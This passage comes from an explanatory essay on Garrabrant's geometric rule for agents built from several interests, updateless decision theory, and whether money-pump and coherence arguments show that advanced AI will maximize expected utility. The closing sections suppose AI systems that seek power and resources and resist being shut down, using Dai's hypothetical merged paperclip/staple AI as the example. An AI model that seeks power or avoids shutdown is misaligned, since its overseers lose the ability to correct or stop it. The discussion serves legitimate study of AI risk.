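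- **Boston:** 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3
- **Atlanta:** 0.515 × 0.58 = 0.2987

Under the policy the couple would have chosen a year ago, they go to Boston, and under the one they would have chosen last week, they go to Atlanta. Both policies are updateless, and the couple's beliefs were reasonable on both dates. A trader who visited them on both dates could charge them for changing the plan to Boston and then for changing it back. Refusing to reconsider therefore protects them only if they always judge their plans from the same standpoint.

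Gustafsson considers several possible standpoints. The start of the decision tree is arbitrary, because we could always draw a tree that begins earlier. Each person's first choice doesn't work when different people make different choices. If Alice decides after heads and Bob after tails, and neither has made a choice before, both will split equally and the original problem returns. The beginning of time would give everyone the same standpoint, but some people might never have existed, and it is doubtful that they have any level of well-being in those cases.

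The weakest part of Garrabrant's reply is its extension to policies the couple never considered. A couple who made a plan can at least use the date when they made it, but a couple who never considered the question would have to decide when they would have thought about Atlanta and Boston, and their choice of city would depend on the date they picked.

### Bargaining once

Alice and Bob can avoid most of these problems by using the geometric rule once, to set a weight for each person's utility, and then keeping those weights. While California has an 80 percent chance, the best plan gives Alice an expected utility of 0.56 and Bob 0.82. A small gain in Alice's expected utility raises the product by a proportion equal to the gain divided by 0.56, and for Bob the divisor is 0.82. The couple can therefore weight Alice's utility by 1/0.56, about 1.79, and Bob's by 1/0.82, about 1.22, and maximize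 the weighted sum from then on.

If the offer fails, the two cities score:

- **Atlanta:** 0.8/0.56 + 0.1/0.82 ≈ 1.55
- **Boston:** 0.5/0.56 + 0.5/0.82 ≈ 1.50

They go to Atlanta as planned, without considering the worlds in which Bob got the job. His good prospects have already lowered his weight in the decision. After the bargain, the couple maximizes the expectation of a single utility function, so they satisfy separability and independence, and the money pumps no longer work.

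This works because of a general fact about convex sets. We can plot every policy on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Choosing between two policies at random can give any point on the line between them, depending on the probabilities, so the available points form a convex set, one without dents or holes. A point is Pareto optimal if no other available point is better for one person without being worse for the other. We can draw a straight line through any such point with the whole set on one side. The line's slope gives two nonnegative weights, and no available policy has a higher weighted sum of expected utilities than the chosen one. The same argument works for any finite number of people.

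Options can tie. In the opening example, the fair coin flip between A and B gives both sub-agents a weight of 2, and A, B and the flip then all score 2. The agent no longer strictly prefers the flip, but it can still flip the coin and accept the result. For this it needs only the weak rule of following a plan unless it prefers to deviate, which didn't help Alice and Bob earlier. *Money-Pump Arguments* objects only to making this rule a requirement of rationality.

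Independence now fails only when we compare couples who start with different problems. If California had never been possible, Alice and Bob would have agreed on Boston, with a weight of 2 each. With an 80 percent chance of California, they get different weights and prefer Atlanta. In either case, they never reverse their ranking of the two cities after the bargain.

A drawback is that the weights also apply to later decisions, including ones that neither Alice nor Bob foresaw. Alice's utility now counts almost one and a half times as much as Bob's, and Bob may feel that he agreed to give way only about the city. The weights also depend on when the couple bargains. A year earlier, the weights would have been 1/0.5 and 1/0.6, and Boston would have beaten Atlanta by about 1.83 to 1.77. But the couple can at least point to the date when they agreed. Fixing the weights by agreement even works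 for Garrabrant's couple who lost the job overnight. If they settled their weights when they accepted the job, expecting 0.5 for Alice and 1 for Bob, the weights are 2 and 1. Atlanta then scores 1.7 and Boston 1.5, so they move to Atlanta without having to ask what they would have planned.

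## What it means for coherence theorems and for AI

Many arguments about advanced AI assume that it will maximize expected utility. The usual defense is that a trader could exploit any other kind of agent. Alice and Bob are a counterexample, provided they always judge their plans from the same standpoint.

### The argument from exploitation

Steve Omohundro sketched this argument in 2008, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs it with three premises:

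- **Exploitability:** an agent that violates any of the four VNM axioms would accept a series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss.
- **Avoidance:** artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people at cognitive tasks, will not be exploitable in this way.
- **Informativeness:** knowing that a system behaves as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

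If the first two premises are true, these systems will satisfy all four axioms. By the VNM theorem, they will behave as if they maximize expected utility, whatever calculations they perform. That conclusion is useful only if the third premise is also true.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known case for the first premise. It relies on dominated strategies, which are strategies that some alternative is certain to beat. Someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion will pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accept two free swaps that lead back to mushroom. They would have been a penny better off keeping the first slice. Yudkowsky describes a large family of coherence theorems, which are said to show that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility must follow a dominated strategy.

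For independence, Yudkowsky adapts Allais's example. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. But they prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a 50 percent chance of nothing mixed in, so these preferences violate independence.

Suppose a switch is set to A, and someone is about to flip a coin. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays whatever the switch is set to. Before the flip, the person faces the second pair of options, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, they face the first pair and pay another penny to move it back, so they have spent two cents to end up with the switch where it started.

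Yudkowsky says in a footnote that the essay's examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. The real argument, according to the main text, is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if an AI is much more capable than we are, we may not be able to spot its mistakes, so it would still look coherent to us.

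### Three doubtful premises

Bales rejects all three premises. The first fails because nobody has found a money pump that works against people who violate continuity. Such a person might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of a disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01 percent risk or any smaller one. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the penny does reduce the risk.

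This objection doesn't help the geometric rule, which satisfies continuity when there are finitely many sub-agents. Bales accepts that money pumps exist for the other three axioms, including independence. Garrabrant's view appears only in a footnote, as the suggestion that the argument fails under a rival decision theory.

Bales's case against the second premise is more relevant to an agent that combines several interests. Developers and market competition will push AI systems to become more competent, and being exploitable can make them less competent. But similar pressures act on companies, and many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Either boards are rarely exploited this way or voting has benefits that outweigh the exploitation.

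Removing every exploitable preference also has drawbacks. The effort could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets, where better-informed traders can take an agent's money even if it satisfies all the axioms. An AI with circular preferences might also not want a successor that satisfies the axioms, because the successor must lack at least one of the AI's preferences and might pay for something the AI considers worse. Alice and Bob would object for the same reason to an adviser who ranked Atlanta and Boston as if California had never been possible.

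The third premise fails because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back may value different foods at different times. We redescribed outcomes in the same way earlier, when "Atlanta" became "Atlanta after losing an 80 percent chance of California". To make predictions, we have to limit which utility functions an AI could plausibly have, which requires knowing something about its goals.

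Bales thinks a weaker argument may still work. Competitive pressure could push AI systems closer to expected utility maximization, especially in situations that they face often and in which someone is likely to exploit them. This argument is plausible, but it gives an AI little reason to abandon a geometric rule that already protects it from the traders it meets.

### Caring about worlds that didn't happen

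Garrabrant made a more basic objection in a LessWrong comment in December 2022. Every argument for utility that Garrabrant knew of assumes or implies that agents who observe something stop caring about the possible worlds in which they would have observed something else. For example, the person in Yudkowsky's switch argument pays the second penny only because they stop caring about the world in which the coin landed heads once it lands tails. An updateless person who wanted B before the flip would leave the switch at B.

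Garrabrant thinks reflectively stable agents, those that wouldn't choose to change how they make decisions, are updateless. A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows why. A perfect predictor flips a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $50. If it lands heads, you get $1 million, but only if you would have paid on tails.

An agent that stops caring about heads once it sees tails will refuse to pay. Before the flip, though, it would rather be an agent that pays, because paying is worth an average of $499,975, so it would rewrite itself if it could. An updateless agent pays and has no reason to rewrite itself.

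This example doesn't violate independence, even though keeping $50 is better than losing it and the ranking reverses when a chance of heads is added. The axiom applies only when the added part is the same for both options, and here the prize on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. An agent that maximizes expected utility over whole policies would also pay. Updateless agents can therefore satisfy independence, and being updateless only removes one argument that they must satisfy it.

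Garrabrant's conclusion is similarly limited. Garrabrant calls expected utility maximization a theoretical mistake in the comment, but also explained that rational agents can have a utility function and don't have to. Updateless decision theory, which chooses a policy instead of a single action, is usually formulated with expected utility. Garrabrant points out that it would work with any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, because each policy leads to a lottery and the agent can pick the policy whose lottery it ranks highest.

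Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the discussion, took this further, arguing that a decision can only be coherent with other decisions. An agent that chooses one policy to cover every situation makes only one decision, so it has no others to compare. We could ask what the agent would have chosen if some policies had been unavailable, but it never faces that choice. Garrabrant agreed, and found it odd that updateless decision theory uses expected utility at all.

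But Nesov didn't think this settled the matter in Garrabrant's favor, because he thought neither theory was complete enough to refute the other. Expected utility theory wrongly ignores the worlds that observations rule out, while a purely updateless theory has no account of coherence between decisions, some kind of which seems important in its own right. Nesov concluded that expected utility is no more a mistake than updatelessness. Alice and Bob's trouble choosing a standpoint supports this, because they needed a reason for last week's plan and last year's plan to agree, and being updateless didn't give them one.

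Nesov's first point also implies that Garrabrant's agents are harder to distinguish from expected utility maximizers. The policy that Alice and Bob choose is also optimal under fixed weights, so someone who watched them carry it out could describe them as maximizing expected utility. The observer could rule this out only by seeing what they choose when the chance of California is different, and an agent that makes only one decision never faces that situation.

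### Which theorems rely on separability?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to the argument on different grounds in 2023. He argued that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The VNM theorem isn't about dominated strategies, and money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how agents choose, and those assumptions could be false.

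Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose someone doesn't prefer a Fabergé egg to their lost wedding album, or the album to the egg. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, they have a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. They could then swap the egg for the album, and the album for the egg minus a dollar, and end up with something worse than they started with without acting against a preference.

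Thornley proposes that agents never choose anything worse than an option they previously turned down. This policy prevents the loss, and Thornley argues that it never requires agents to act against their preferences if they know which choices are coming. Gustafsson replied that the policy is a form of resolute choice, and that an option the agent no longer has shouldn't affect what it does now. Thornley answered that the question is how advanced AI will behave, not what rationality requires, and that an AI could easily remember what it turned down.

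Like Garrabrant, Thornley escapes the money pump by giving up separability, but their agents need different reasons for doing so. Thornley's agent has no preference between the options when it follows its policy, whereas Alice and Bob have a preference between Atlanta and Boston that depends on what might have happened.

A reviewer who nominated Yudkowsky's essay for LessWrong's annual review thought that most critics of coherence theorems know only the VNM theorem. The reviewer agreed that its assumptions are too strong, but thought that the complete class theorem and Leonard Savage's theorem avoid the usual objections. The main results differ in what they assume:

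| Result | Conclusion | Relies on separability? |
|---|---|---|
| VNM theorem | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms maximize expected utility | No, but it assumes independence |
| Savage's theorem | Much the same, with probabilities derived from preferences | No, but it assumes a condition similar to independence |
| Dutch book argument for probabilities | People whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | No, but it concerns beliefs, not preferences |
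| Money pumps for completeness and independence | Agents that violate these axioms can end up paying for what they could have kept | Yes |
| Hammond's 1988 result | Agents that follow through on their plans satisfy independence | Yes |
| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | No |

The complete class theorem is the most serious challenge to Garrabrant's claim that every argument for utility requires the agent to stop caring about worlds that its observations rule out. The theorem appears to be an exception because it compares whole policies before the agent observes anything.

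But the theorem guarantees only that some set of probabilities makes the chosen policy optimal in a single decision problem. Another problem may need a different set. Alice and Bob's weights also vary between problems, because they depend on how likely California was, though they apply to people instead of possible worlds. Independence is a condition on how choices in different problems relate to each other, so the theorem doesn't establish it. As Thornley notes, the theorem also assumes completeness and transitivity.

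### AI systems made of several interests

The geometric rule is designed for agents that represent several interests, as some AI systems may. Wei Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and a war could leave both with nothing, so they consider merging into a single new AI.

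Suppose the merged AI would have a 90 percent chance of success if it pursued paperclips and 80 percent if it pursued staples. If it maximizes the sum of their utilities, it will always pursue paperclips, and the staple AI will refuse to merge. Choosing the goal by a fair coin flip gives the paperclip AI a 45 percent chance of success and the staple AI a 40 percent chance, which both may prefer to war. But an expected utility maximizer can't prefer the coin flip to both pursuing paperclips and pursuing staples. Dai concludes that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into one that is irrational by the usual standard.

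One reply is that they could flip the coin first and then build an ordinary AI that maximizes the winner's utility. This would give each of them the same chance without violating independence. It works better here than fixed weights, which would make the two goals exactly tied, so that if the merged AI later became slightly more optimistic about paperclips, it would pursue them for certain.

The AI that loses the coin flip has a strong incentive to back out, so both AIs would have to hand over their resources before the coin landed or bind themselves some other way. An AI that would probably win a war also may not accept a fair coin. With these qualifications, the reply shows that a fair merger doesn't need a lasting preference for randomization.

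Dai's second example is harder to solve with a coin flip. Two AIs find a safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. Alone, each would expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from either guess, so it would try neither. If they flipped a coin to decide whose beliefs to use, each would expect the merged AI to waste a dollar whenever the other AI won the flip. The geometric rule doesn't solve this either, because it assumes that the sub-agents agree on the probabilities.

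### Economies and groups of groups

Economies may be a real example of powerful systems that violate independence. Anna Salamon, in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, credits the idea to Garrabrant. Suppose some people care a lot about a possible drought and spend money preparing for it. If there is no drought, they have less money left to influence what the economy produces. Adding a chance of drought therefore changes what the economy produces when no drought occurs, just as Bob's chance of a job reduced his influence over where to live.

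Economies have nevertheless become better at producing things over time, so violating independence hasn't stopped them from growing more capable. Salamon calls them only a "maybe-example" because she knows of no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from armies, thieves or people who would corrupt its central bank. She also doesn't know how an expected utility maximizer would stop parts of itself from adopting new goals.

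Groups can also bargain with other groups, and the result may depend on how their members are organized. The 2025 explainer of Garrabrant's sequence shows this for two groups that each use Nash bargaining internally. The following numbers illustrate its point. Each person's number is their gain over leaving their group, and a group's score is the product of its members' gains:

| | First group | Second group | All four people bargain | The two groups bargain |
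|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal between groups | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | | |
| Plan 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 × 6 = 36 | (6 − 1) × (6 − 3) = 15 |
| Plan 2 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 3.5 = 3.5 | 12 × 3.5 = 42 | (12 − 1) × (3.5 − 3) = 5.5 |

If all four people bargain together, they choose Plan 2. If the groups bargain, they choose Plan 1, because each group first subtracts the score it would have without a deal. The difference disappears if both scores are zero, but that happens only if someone in each group gains nothing from belonging to it.

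According to the explainer, this would disappoint Garrabrant, who hoped the same rules would work at every scale. Geometric averages combine neatly when everyone keeps the same zero point, so the problem comes from setting a new zero for each group. Anyone building an AI from teams of smaller agents would have to choose the zeros, and that choice could change what the whole system does.

### What this means for predicting AI

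None of this shows that AI systems will follow the geometric rule. When a commenter asked whether learned systems would be updateless, Garrabrant said probably not, at least when humans lose control. Garrabrant thought that systems able to understand and modify themselves might quickly become reflectively stable, and therefore updateless, but wasn't certain of that either.

A language model could rank outcomes consistently and still violate independence, as the geometric rule does. To test for independence, researchers would have to offer the model two options and a coin flip between them, and check whether it reliably prefers the flip to both. They could also add the same chance of a third outcome to each option and see whether the model's preference reverses. They would still need to check that the model wasn't choosing the flip just to avoid taking sides out of politeness.

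Agents that violate independence aren't necessarily safer, either. The post that prompted Garrabrant's comment argues that the case for AI risk doesn't depend on expected utility. Systems with goals can have reasons to seek power whether or not they satisfy the VNM axioms, and people may build power-seeking systems because they are useful. Dai's merged AI, for example, might flip a fair coin to choose between making paperclips and staples, but more resources would improve its chances of achieving either goal, and being shut down would prevent it from achieving either.
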